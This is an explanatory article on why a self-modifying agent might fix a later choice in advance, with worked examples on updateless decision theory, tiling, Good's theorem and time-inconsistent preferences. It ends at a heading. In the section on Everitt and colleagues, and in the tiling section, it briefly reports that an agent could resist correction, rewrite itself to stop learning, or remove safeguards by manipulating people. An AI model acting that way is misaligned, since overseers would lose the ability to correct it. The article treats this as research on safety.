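# Why a Self-Modifying Agent Might Prefer a Known Future Choice to a Better but Uncertain One

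## What does it mean to prefer a known choice to a better one?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. An agent that faces several decisions in a row can often settle a later one early, as a traveller does by buying a non-refundable ticket. A program that can edit its own code can go further and rewrite the part that would have made the later decision. In this section, a *fixed choice* is a later decision that the agent settles in advance by changing itself, and a *free choice* is one it leaves to its later self, which will pick whatever looks best at the time.

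An agent can reason correctly and still prefer to fix a later choice in advance, even if it ranks the fixed choice as inferior. It may do so even when it trusts its later self to want the same things and take the best option it can see. The agent also has to act now, and the value of its present action may depend on what it does later. If the later choice is fixed, the agent knows what it will be and can choose a present action that suits it, whereas it would have to guess at a free choice.

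Suppose a caterer is cooking a dinner tomorrow. Tonight she must order either white or red wine, and tomorrow morning she will buy either fish or lamb at the market. She has a dozen dinners that week, so at the market she won't remember which wine she ordered for this one, and the order slip will be in the office. She can commit to lamb tonight by phoning the butcher, but she can't commit to fish because the fishmonger sells only what the boats bring in that morning. The numbers below show how successful the dinner would be in each case.

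| | Fish tomorrow | Lamb tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| White wine tonight | 10 | 2 |
| Red wine tonight | 3 | 8 |

Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that she will come home with fish. If she leaves the dish open, her best order is white wine, which gives her 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average (red gives 5). If she orders the lamb now, she can order red wine and get 8. So she orders the lamb, even though fish with white wine would have been a better dinner and she thinks she would probably have bought fish.

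She can trust her own competence and still not know tonight what she will buy tomorrow, because she can't yet tell what she will guess about the wine. At the market she will choose sensibly, buying the dish that looks best given that guess. With these numbers, that means fish if she puts the chance of white above 5 in 13 (about 38%), and lamb if she puts it below.

### Observations, policies and self-modification

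The vocabulary for such cases comes largely from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when an agent that can modify itself will choose not to. It distinguishes an *agent-moment*, which is an agent at the time of a single decision, from the agent over its whole life. The caterer on the phone and the caterer at the market are two agent-moments of one person.

An *observation* is everything an agent-moment has to go on, including its memory. If the caterer remembered her order, "at the market, having ordered white" and "at the market, having ordered red" would be two different observations, and she could choose the matching dish for each. Because she forgets, she has the same observation whichever wine she ordered.

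A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might face, for instance "on the phone, order white; at the market, buy fish". A *policy-point* is one entry of that rule, such as "at the market, buy fish".

*Expected utility* is the average worth of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. With the dish still undecided, ordering white wine has an expected utility of 6.8 and ordering red has 5. The *argmax* is the option with the highest expected utility, so here the maximum is 6.8 and the argmax is "white". To choose by argmax is to take that option, whatever it turns out to be. The caterer can therefore be quite sure tonight that she will choose by argmax tomorrow and still have no idea whether she will choose fish or lamb.

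Demski and colleagues treat self-modification as a kind of action. They label some of the agent's actions as self-modifying and give each a list of the policy-points, or entries in the agent's policy, that it forces. Each self-modifying action has a twin that looks the same from outside but changes nothing inside the agent. In their example, a robot takes a soldering iron to its own circuits, and in the twin action it only pretends to solder. In the simplest case, a self-modifying action forces exactly one policy-point. For example, a mechanical caterer might order red wine and, in the same step, rewrite its code so that it buys lamb at the market. In the twin action, it orders the red wine but leaves its code as it was.

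This is a simplified picture. A real program would change its policy by editing its source code, and the edit might not change the policy as intended. In the 2025 paper, the modification always works. Demski's *understanding trust project update*, from early 2026, describes a follow-up paper that drops this assumption. There, the agent estimates that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation.

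### The value of fixing and the value of leaving free

The expression w(a, b) means the agent's expected utility, by its present beliefs, if it does a now and b later. The caterer's table lists values of w, including w(white, fish) = 10 and w(red, lamb) = 8. This notation comes from *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note that builds on the paper by Demski and colleagues.

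If the agent fixes the later choice as b, it knows b when it picks a, so it picks the a that goes best with b:

value of fixing b = max over a of w(a, b)

If the agent leaves the later choice free, it has to pick a single a to serve for every b that may come. Let p(b) be the probability it gives to its later self doing b:

value of leaving free = max over a of [ sum over b of p(b) × w(a, b) ]

The agent prefers to fix b when fixing it is worth more than leaving the choice free. For the caterer, fixing lamb is worth 8 and leaving the dish free is worth 6.8. Fixing fish would be worth 10, but the caterer can't do that because the fishmonger doesn't take orders.

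On these formulas, fixing the best later option never does worse than leaving the choice free, because an average can never exceed the largest number that goes into it. More surprisingly, fixing an option the agent knows to be second-best can also do better than leaving the choice free.

Both formulas rest on simplifying assumptions. The formula for fixing applies only if the act of fixing a choice neither adds to nor subtracts from the agent's reward. Demski and colleagues ensure this with what they call a fairness assumption, which says that the world responds to what the agent does and not to the details of how it thinks. A world that punished programs for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair in their sense. If the butcher charged a fee for phone orders, the caterer would have to subtract it from her 8.

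The formula for leaving the later choice free assumes that the agent learns nothing new about how good the options are before making it. If the caterer could see at the market that the lamb was bad, she would buy lamb only when it was worth buying, and the plain average would understate the value of waiting. The formula also assumes that the beliefs about b are the same for every a. If the agent's present action is evidence about its later one, p(b) has to be replaced with p(b given a), the probability of b if the agent does a.

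### Why this is not risk aversion

The agent here maximises only expected utility, so a sure 8 and a coin-flip between 16 and 0 are worth the same to it. Economists call an agent risk-averse if it will accept a sure sum that is smaller than the average payout of a gamble, but the caterer's choice of a safe 8 over a gamble on 10 does not come from such an aversion to risking utility. If a person dislikes risking money, the utilities she attaches to sums of money already reflect that dislike, so no further adjustment for risk is needed.

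Changing the example shows the difference. Suppose first that the wine doesn't affect the dinner, so fish scores 10 and lamb scores 8 with either bottle. The caterer is still just as unsure about tomorrow's dish, but leaving it free is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, while fixing lamb is still worth 8, so she leaves it free. If she liked certainty for its own sake, she would still have some reason to place the phone order. But her reason for fixing the dish was that it let her prepare, and now there is nothing to prepare.

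The lamb in the original table could itself be a gamble, tender half the time and tough the other half, with nobody able to tell which before it leaves the oven. It would then score 16 or 0 with red wine and 4 or 0 with white. The averages are still 8 and 2, so the caterer still orders the lamb, even though this gives her a one-in-two chance of a ruined dinner. If she had left the dish open and ordered white wine, the chance would have been one in five. She gains certainty about her own later action, not about the outcome, and she wants that certainty only so that she knows which wine to order.

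Her beliefs about herself matter just as much. If she were 90% sure of buying fish, leaving the choice of dish open would be worth 9.2 with white wine, so she would not call the butcher.

### Updateless decision theory, tiling and the Vingean principle

Most of the recent work on this preference concerns agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to under its prior beliefs, the ones it held before its current observation. The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Once you have seen heads, you gain nothing by paying, and agents following the better-known decision theories would refuse. But before the flip, a policy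 of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so a UDT agent pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is meant to make an agent act as if it had already made the commitments it would have wanted, so that it doesn't need to make any. Whether it succeeds depends on the version. UDT 1.0, Dai's original rule, picks the best response to the present observation while the agent is unsure what it does in other situations. The agent can therefore fail to coordinate with itself, as Dai noticed, for instance in a game with two buttons and an erased memory. UDT 1.1, his 2010 repair, optimises the whole policy at once. The caterer with her 60% reasons as UDT 1.0 prescribes. Under UDT 1.1 she would work out "white, then fish" as a single plan on the phone, work out the same plan again at the market, and get her 10 without the butcher's help.

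*Tiling* is the question of which properties an agent keeps when it is free to rewrite itself. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them in its later self, so they repeat through time like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues define this in terms of trust: one agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify it. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. The caterer on the phone does not trust her later self at the market, although she doesn't think that self is stupid or ill-disposed. If the butcher stopped taking phone orders, she could no longer fix the choice in advance, and the distrust would disappear. A preference for fixing a later choice is thus a failure of tiling, because the agent prefers not to leave the dish to its later self's argmax when it has the chance to change that.

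Research on tiling began with agents that reason by formal proof. Löb's theorem was an obstacle because it limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. By the mid-2010s, tiling was an established topic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its own more capable successors. Demski and colleagues study tiling for the sake of AI safety, because a designer who builds a safeguard into a highly capable system must also make sure the system won't be motivated to remove it, either by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. Demski and colleagues also want the theory to help explain when humans can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions, though they grant that tiling theorems are still far from practical use as advice.

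The subject is hard because an account of self-trust must work even when the agent cannot predict its later self's specific actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set this requirement in 2013 and called it the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, illustrates the idea with chess programs. As we grow more confident of a program's strength, we become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives a similar example about one's own thinking. A chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be, but would not bother if they expected the thinking to be aimed at losing.

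An agent that could foresee its later choice would have much less of a problem. If the caterer were certain of buying fish, the value of leaving the dish open would be calculated from the fish column alone. It would be 10, the same as fixing fish. UDT 1.1 gets its good result in a similar way, by computing every entry of the policy at once. Demski and colleagues consider this unrealistic for any powerful agent, because such an agent will have to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. UDT 1.0 is closer to how such an agent would have to work, but it can end up ordering the lamb.

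## When is a fixed worse choice worth more than a free better one?

The caterer stops wanting to order the lamb in advance once she is more than 75% sure she would buy fish, because buying white wine and leaving the dish open is then worth more than the 8 she can get from the lamb. A game with simpler payoffs makes it easier to see what this threshold depends on.

### The button game

Demski and colleagues use a two-button game to show how UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. An experimenter tells an agent the payoffs, then asks it to press either a red button or a green one. He then erases its memory of the press but not of the payoffs, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again.

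| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | $10 | $0 |
| First press red | $0 | $5 |

The best plan is to press green twice. But a UDT 1.0 agent chooses one press at a time, based on what it believes about the other press. If it expects the other press to be red, green will probably earn nothing and red will probably earn $5, so it presses red. Demski and colleagues make this point in words and add that the outcome depends on the agent's prior. The thresholds below are illustrative calculations from their payoffs, not published results, and they treat a dollar as a unit of utility.

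Let q be the probability, in the agent's eyes, that the other press is green. Suppose for now that q is the same whichever button the agent presses itself. Then:

value of pressing green = 10q

value of pressing red = 5(1 − q)

Pressing green and pressing red have equal expected value at q = 1/3. Two green presses are worth twice as much as two red ones, so the agent presses red only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the other press is red.

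If the first agent-moment can modify itself, it can press red and, in the same step, rewrite its code to press red on its second turn too. Under *Fine-Grained Fairness*, an exact form of Demski and colleagues' fairness assumption for such cases, the modification is worth what its twin action would be worth if the agent already knew that its later self would press red. Pressing red when the other press is known to be red earns $5, so fixing red is worth 5 whatever q is.

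| q (chance that the other press is green) | Press green | Press red | Best with the later press free | Fix red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1.5 | 7 | 5 |

Fixing red beats leaving the later press free whenever q lies between 0 and 1/2. The advantage is largest at q = 1/3, where the agent has no idea which button to press.

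When q is below 1/3, the agent would have pressed red anyway, and the modification only removes the chance that a later green press fails to match. When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, the agent would have pressed green. The modification then changes both presses, and the agent gives up any chance of the $10 to guarantee the $5.

In the second case, the agent may fix red even when leaving the later press free would earn it more. Suppose q is 0.4 and the later self, with its memory gone, also gives a 40% chance to the first press having been green. If left free, the later self would do the same calculation as the first agent-moment and press green. Both presses would then be green, and the agent would collect $10 instead of the $5 it gets by fixing red. The first agent-moment's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't know what its later self will believe about the first press, so 40% is its best estimate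 of the chance that the later self will press green. If it could run its later self's calculation in advance, it would raise q to 1 and leave the press free.

The same reasoning works for other payoffs. If two green presses pay H, two red presses pay a smaller sum L, and a mismatch pays nothing, then fixing red is better whenever q is above 0 and below L/H. If two reds paid $9 instead of $5, the agent would fix red unless it was at least 90% sure of a later green press. If they paid $1, it would leave the press free whenever it was at least 10% sure. So the better the second-best outcome, the more confidence an agent needs in its later self before it will try for the best one.

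### Which choices can the agent fix?

An agent that can fix red may also be able to fix green. It would then press green now, force a green press later, and get 10, which is better than fixing red at every value of q. The agent chooses the worse strategy only because its list of possible modifications doesn't include the better one.

In the button game, a program can rewrite itself to press red but not green, for no stated reason. In the framework of Demski and colleagues, whoever writes the decision problem also chooses which self-modifying actions exist, and can easily make a lopsided list. The caterer's list is lopsided because the butcher takes orders and the fishmonger doesn't. In real life, people can often commit only to what is already on sale, built or agreed, and the better option may not be any of these yet.

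An agent might also have both modifications but, contrary to the simple framework, find one of them unreliable. Suppose the rewrite to red always works, while the rewrite to green works with probability s and otherwise leaves the later press as it was. Trying to fix green is then worth 10 × (s + (1 − s)q). At q = 0.4 this exceeds 5 as soon as s is above 1/6, so trying to fix green is better than fixing red even if the rewrite fails four times in five. At q = 0.1 the rewrite would have to work about 44% of the time. An agent with both modifications will therefore settle for red only if the green one is quite unreliable, so in this game the preference for a fixed worse choice is rather easy to remove by adding an option.

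### When one choice is evidence about another

So far the agent has treated its two presses as unrelated, with the same q whichever button it presses. This is strange, because the same program makes both presses, with the same payoffs and in almost the same situation. Pressing green on one turn therefore gives the agent some reason to think that it pressed, or will press, green on the other.

UDT 1.0 evaluates each action by supposing that the agent takes it, and that supposition can shift the agent's beliefs about the rest of its policy. If the two presses match with probability c, whichever colour the agent picks, then green is worth 10c and red is worth 5c. The agent therefore always presses green, and leaving the later press free is worth 10c. Fixing red is still worth 5, so it is better only if c is below 1/2.

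That threshold is low. An agent has no motive to fix red if it thinks its two presses are at least as likely to agree as not. If a green press now has at least an even chance of being followed by a green press later, pressing green is worth at least 5 without any modification, regardless of how reliably red presses would match.

Demski and colleagues note an extreme version of this in a footnote. If the experimenter didn't tell the agent which turn it was on, the agent would make the same observation on both turns, and one policy-point would govern both presses. UDT 1.0 would then choose green every time, because supposing that it presses green on this observation means supposing that it does so twice. The agent has two policy-points to coordinate only because it knows which turn it is on.

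Some would reject that step. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a paper on players who forget, describes a controversy about decision points that a player reaches more than once in a game without being able to tell. A player considering a change of plan might assume that she would make the same change every time she reaches such a point, or only this once. UDT 1.0 makes the first assumption and gets $10. An agent that made the second, and expected itself to press red on the other occasion, would press red and get $5, even though its two situations were indistinguishable.

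### Dai's two copies

In the button game, the agent does better without fixing anything the more alike it thinks its two choices are, but only because the best plan is to take the same action twice. Wei Dai's 2010 post on the explicit optimisation of global strategy had already described a problem in which this likeness makes the agent do worse. According to Demski and colleagues, the discovery that UDT 1.0 has trouble coordinating with itself goes back to that post.

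In Dai's problem, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything.

Copy 1 considers what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, and both copies get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then copy 1 expects $10 from either option, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and may as well choose A too. The example shows that an agent can optimise each response separately, while accounting for the logical connection between its copies, and still miss the best overall strategy, contrary to what Dai had previously assumed.

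UDT 1.0 can succeed here if copy 1 is already sure that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is already sure that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. People given the problem often choose this pairing because it follows alphabetical order, but UDT 1.0 gives the agent no grounds for holding these beliefs. In UDT 1.1, Dai's repair, each copy first finds the best assignment of options to numbers and then chooses the option assigned to its own number.

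Dai's copies cannot rewrite each other, but the same payoffs can be given to a single agent that chooses twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 if its two choices differ and nothing if they match. If it thinks they will match with probability c, leaving the later choice free is worth 10 × (1 − c), while choosing A now and fixing B for later is worth 10. An agent that is 90% sure its choices will match values the free choice at 1, so it would gain 9 by choosing A now and fixing B. In the button game, an agent with the same 90% estimate would value the free choice at 9 and would refuse to fix red.

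An agent can be nearly certain that its later self will reason exactly as it does and still have good reason to interfere, if making the same choice twice leads to a bad outcome. So how well an agent can predict itself and how similar its agent-moments are don't by themselves determine whether it should interfere.

### Forgetful players in game theory

Game theorists have long studied this kind of problem as *imperfect recall*. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), a paper on the value of information, gives a standard definition of perfect recall. A player has it if, whenever she can't tell two situations apart, she has made the same observations and taken the same actions on the way to both. The agent in the button game lacks perfect recall because its second turn looks the same to it whether it pressed green or red on its first.

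The *multiselves* approach treats a forgetful player as a team of agents who share her payoffs but act independently, each in a different situation. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) traces this approach to Harold Kuhn's work of 1953. The agents are close to what Demski and colleagues call agent-moments. A pattern of play is a *multiselves equilibrium* if each agent makes the best choice given what the others do.

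Pressing green twice is an equilibrium of the button game in this sense, but so is pressing red twice, because red is the best choice if the other press is red. *Imperfect-Recall Games* contains a similar example in which a player makes two successive decisions and can go left at each. If she assumes that she will go left at the second, her best choice at the first is also left, so going left both times is an equilibrium, even though the game has another.

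*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that these results come from the player's assumption, at each decision, that she has no influence over her other choices. The best overall plan is always an equilibrium, but worse plans can be equilibria too. According to the same literature, a forgetful player may settle for a worse equilibrium because finding the best plan is computationally hard, even when she is playing alone. This gives some support to Demski and colleagues' view that a realistic agent will have to make its decisions one at a time.

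These equilibria differ from the case of the agent that fixes red, however, because each member of the team is right about what the others do. An agent that always presses red, and knows it, has a q of 0. It gets 5 whether it leaves the later press free or fixes it to red, so it gains nothing from the modification. It would prefer to fix green, but that is a preference for a better choice and isn't puzzling. Being stuck in a bad pattern is therefore not enough to make an agent prefer fixing the worse option, because the agent must also be unsure what it will do.

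Such uncertainty can be accurate. The button game has another equilibrium, in which the agent presses at random each turn, with a one-in-three chance of green. At those odds the two buttons are worth the same, so neither agent-moment can gain by choosing differently. Each estimates the other's behavior correctly, yet the game is worth only $3.33 to them. Fixing red would raise that to $5. In the earlier case, where both agent-moments put the chance of green at 40%, fixing red lost the agent $5 because its estimate was wrong.

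### When the later self will know more

In the button game, waiting itself has no advantage, because the agent learns nothing between its two turns that would help it choose. In most real cases it would learn something. People usually postpone a decision because they expect to know more later, so a fair test of the preference for a known choice should let the agent learn while it waits.

Doubts about one's later self are often doubts about its character. *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, an essay on conflict between an agent's successive selves, describes a man called Dean who won't go to bed early because he doesn't believe he will work hard the next day even if rested. But in the next example, which is again only an illustration, the later self is diligent, wants the same things as the earlier one, and is better informed.

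Suppose the caterer's client will ring her tomorrow morning to say whether the guests want fish or lamb. Tonight she thinks both are equally likely. Serving the dish they want adds v to the value of the dinner, and serving a dish that goes with the wine adds m. White goes with fish and red with lamb. As before, she must order the wine tonight, and at the market she won't remember which wine she ordered.

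If she leaves the dish open, she will buy whatever the guests want and get v. Whichever wine she orders will go with the dish half the time, so on average she also gets half of m. If she phones the butcher tonight to order lamb, she can order red wine to go with it and get m. The guests will want lamb half the time, so on average she also gets half of v.

value of leaving the dish open = v + m/2

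value of fixing the lamb = v/2 + m

Fixing is better whenever m is greater than v. If v is 6 and m is 10, leaving the dish open is worth 11 and fixing the lamb is worth 13.

The fixed choice is worse than the free one because she will know by tomorrow which dish the guests want, and if she has already fixed the lamb, she will serve the wrong dish half the time. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a single decision worse in expectation. She still chooses to ignore what she will learn because it arrives after the wine order, and if she acted on it, the dish would not match the wine half the time.

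If she could know tonight which dish she was going to buy, she would order the wine to match, the guests would get what they wanted, and the dinner would be worth 16. She would therefore prefer her later self's choice to fixing the lamb if she could learn it in time. Fixing the lamb recovers 2 of the 5 points that she loses by not knowing.

### What the preference requires

These examples have two features in common, and without either of them the preference goes away.

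Fixing a worse choice is worthwhile only if the agent's actions have to fit together. When the wine made no difference to the dinner, the caterer had nothing to prepare for and left the dish open. The actions also have to affect each other enough. In the example with the client's call, a good match has to be worth more than serving the dish the guests want. In the button game, a mismatch destroys everything, so the agent fixes red even when its doubt is moderate.

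The earlier agent-moment must also not know what the later one will do, and the later one must not know what the earlier one did. If the experimenter left the agent's memory alone, the agent would press green after a green press, since that earns $10 and red would earn nothing. The first agent-moment could count on this and press green safely. More generally, a later self that can see the earlier action a will choose whichever b goes best with it, so the agent can pick the a that leads to the largest number in the whole table, and no fixed choice can be worth more than that.

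The same holds when the later self learns something new. Suppose the caterer keeps the order slip in her pocket, as a simple message from one agent-moment to the next, with v still at 6 and m at 10. If the slip lists red wine and the guests want lamb, she buys lamb and the dinner is worth 16. If it lists red and the guests want fish, she still buys lamb, because matching the wine scores 10 and pleasing the guests scores only 6. The dinner is worth 13 on average, the same as if she had phoned the butcher to fix the lamb. If pleasing the guests mattered more than matching the wine, she would buy fish in the second case and do better than if she had fixed the lamb. So when she has the slip, she never gains anything by phoning.

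A link in the other direction also removes the reason to fix a worse choice. If a caterer is already certain what she will buy, forcing a different dish helps only if that dish is part of a better combination of dish and purchases.

A weak link may not help. Suppose the caterer has no slip but has a hazy memory of the order, which points to the right wine with probability r. If the guests ask for the dish that doesn't go with the wine she remembers, she can follow their wishes, which is worth 6 + 10 × (1 − r), or trust her memory, which is worth 10r. Trusting her memory is better only when r is above 0.8. Below that, she buys what the guests want, as she would with no memory of the order, and the dinner is still worth 11. The dinner is worth 12 when r is 0.9 and reaches 13 only when she is certain, so if she is any less than certain, she would still rather phone the butcher tonight.

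## What if the later self will know more or want something else?

When the caterer phones the butcher, she gives up the chance to act on her client's call. The usual advice is to wait if waiting has no downside and you will know more later. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. His theorem is the standard argument for leaving choices open, and an agent can have good reason to fix a choice where the theorem's conditions fail.

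### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or make a free observation first and choose afterwards. Suppose also that it *conditionalises*, which means that its new probability for any claim is its old probability for that claim given what it has observed. Write g(k, j) for the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Then:

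value of choosing now = max over j of [ sum over k of g(k, j) ]

value of observing first = sum over k of [ max over j of g(k, j) ]

An agent that chooses now must use the same act j in every term of the sum. An agent that waits can use the best act for each result, so every term, and therefore the total, is at least as large. The two totals are equal only if a single act is best, or tied for best, for every result.

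For example, suppose the caterer has to decide where to serve a garden party, and rain is as likely as not.

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 10 | 0 |
| Hall | 4 | 8 |
| Covered terrace | 7 | 7 |

If she decides now, she picks the terrace, which is worth 7 (the lawn averages 5 and the hall 6). If she can wait and look at the sky, she will use the lawn when it is dry and the hall when it rains, for an average of 9. Even an imperfect forecast can help. If it is right four times in five, the lawn is worth 8 after a forecast of dry weather and the hall is worth 7.2 after a forecast of rain, so waiting for the forecast is worth 7.6. If it is right only three times in five, the terrace remains the best choice whatever the forecast, so having it neither helps nor harms her.

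Brian Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the proof to cases in which the agent thinks for longer, as any realistic agent-moment will, but learns nothing from outside. The agent only has to regard the coming change in its beliefs as an improvement. If it supposes that its later self will give a claim a probability of 70%, it must also give the claim 70% on that supposition.

Good's result has exceptions, however. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and attributes the problem to the proof's assumptions. Skyrms illustrates the conditions with examples. Observing must not change the situation, as it does in the film where Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalise and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to reverse everything he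 learns has no reason to wait for evidence, and neither does a compulsive loser who will learn correctly and then pick the worst act.

The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its acts. It fails in *evidential decision theory*, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. Skyrms illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb's problem, in which you may take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected you to leave the clear one. An evidential decision theorist takes just the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Now suppose the predictor offers him a look inside first, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who look. He knows that he will take both boxes once he has seen the contents, which is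 evidence that the million is not there. So he refuses free information to control his later choice.

The caterer has trouble with the wine because a different condition of Good's theorem fails. She forgets her order, so her beliefs at the market are not just her old beliefs updated on a new observation. If she had the order slip in her pocket, then by Good's theorem she would lose nothing by leaving the choice of dish open.

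### Self-modification with a stable goal

Good's agent can choose whether to wait, but it can't rewrite itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that can. In their model, each action includes both something the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, instead of its next policy. They compared three kinds of agent.

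| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its future actions to come from | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

In one example, a program that plays chess for reward finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function to give every outcome the top score. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because its future will be perfect by the new function. An ignorant agent doesn't see that a rewrite will change what it does, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent sees that its rewritten self would have no reason to win at chess. That is a loss by its present utility function, so it leaves the bug alone.

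Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. At each step, adopting a policy that would act worse than the original after some observation would lower the agent's current expected utility, because the agent gives every observation some probability. The agent could keep the original policy instead, so an optimal agent will not adopt the worse one. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. The newer result covers all its optimal policies, including those that break ties at random, but it guarantees good choices only in situations the agent actually reaches.

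The model leaves out the caterer's problem, so the theorem doesn't prove in general that an agent with a stable goal can trust itself. A policy in this model responds to the entire history of actions and observations, so no later self forgets what an earlier one did. The agent also evaluates complete policies, so it knows what its later self would do after each observation. Under the Vingean principle, we can't assume it knows this. The theorem therefore rules out a change of goal as a reason for an agent to interfere with itself, but only in a setting where the agent doesn't have to guess how it will choose later.

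Designers don't always want an agent's goal to stay the same, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned, the agent will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning, because a later self with a different utility function would threaten its current goal.

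### When the later self has different preferences

People can't usually freeze their preferences. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) argued that a person who makes the best plan today will generally not keep to it when she is free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as she expected.

The cause is the way people discount later pleasures. Strotz imagines looking forward to champagne on 26 September. He might value it more because the date is his birthday, and this extra weight stays the same as the day approaches. He might also value it less because it is far off, but this discount shrinks as the date gets closer. His view of which days matter most can therefore change simply because time has passed.

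Strotz showed that a person will keep to her plan when she reconsiders it only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, meaning that each extra year of delay reduces the weight she gives to spending by the same proportion. The importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same to her in 1956 as it will be in 1957, so she has no reason to change how she divides her spending between them. Strotz thought that most people start out discounting the near future more steeply and have to learn to plan consistently.

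An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A collector has one bottle of wine that is still improving. Drinking it would give her 4 units of pleasure today, 7 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Each day, she counts that day's pleasure in full and all later pleasure at half.

| When she drinks the bottle | Worth, judged today | Worth, judged tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | |
| Tomorrow | 3.5 | 7 |
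| The day after | 5 | 5 |

Today she would like to keep the bottle until the day after tomorrow. But tomorrow she will prefer to drink it at once.

A naive planner doesn't foresee this. She keeps the bottle today, intending to wait, and opens it tomorrow. Judged by her preferences today, that outcome is worth 3.5, the least of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that each seem well suited to a person's concerns but together serve them badly. Strotz calls people who never notice the pattern spendthrifts.

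A planner who does foresee it may bind herself. If the collector can leave the bottle with a friend who will not return it before the day after tomorrow, she gets the 5 she wanted. Strotz found this sort of behaviour in many places, from savings clubs with poor returns to his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so.

If she can't bind herself, she can still plan consistently by choosing the best plan that her later selves will actually follow. They won't wait until the day after tomorrow, so she can drink the wine today for 4 or tomorrow for 3.5, and she opens it today. By her preferences today, this is worse than her ideal plan, and she would give up anything less than 1 unit to have the friend's help. She also drinks the bottle a day earlier than she would if she didn't understand her own impatience.

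With a constant discount of 20% a day, the conflict disappears. Today she values the three dates at 4, 5.6 and 6.4, and tomorrow she will still prefer to wait, because waiting will be worth 8 to her and not waiting 7.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another solution in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He called the naive planner *myopic* and the consistent planner *sophisticated*, and contrasted both with a *resolute* chooser, who adopts the best plan and then acts on it at each later step because she adopted it. A resolute collector keeps her bottle until the day after tomorrow without needing a friend or a lock.

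Strotz had already stated the main objection, which is that it is not rational to obey an old plan merely because it was once the best, if it no longer is. Tomorrow the collector will have the bottle in front of her and will value drinking it at 7 and waiting at 5. Her earlier self's preference for waiting doesn't seem to give her any reason to accept the 5.

McClennen's reply is pragmatic. He judges a way of choosing by how well it serves the person who uses it, and resoluteness serves the collector better than sophistication does. It also serves tomorrow's self better. She gets something she values at 5 if today's self can count on her to wait, but nothing if today's self expects her to give in and therefore drinks the wine.

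A critic can answer that by tomorrow the danger of finding an empty rack has passed, and the collector only has to choose between 7 and 5. The disagreement is about whether to judge the rationality of each act separately or of the way of choosing that leads to it. People disagree about counterfactual mugging for much the same reason. A UDT agent that pays Omega after seeing heads acts on its earlier beliefs, as the resolute collector acts on her earlier preferences.

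Even if McClennen is right about what is rational, the collector must still estimate how likely she is to be resolute. If she thinks she will keep to the plan with probability r, keeping the bottle today is worth 5r + 3.5(1 − r). This is more than the 4 she can have by drinking it now only if r is above one-third. She can therefore accept McClennen's argument and still open the bottle today, if she thinks her chance of keeping to the plan is below one-third.

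### Preferences over menus

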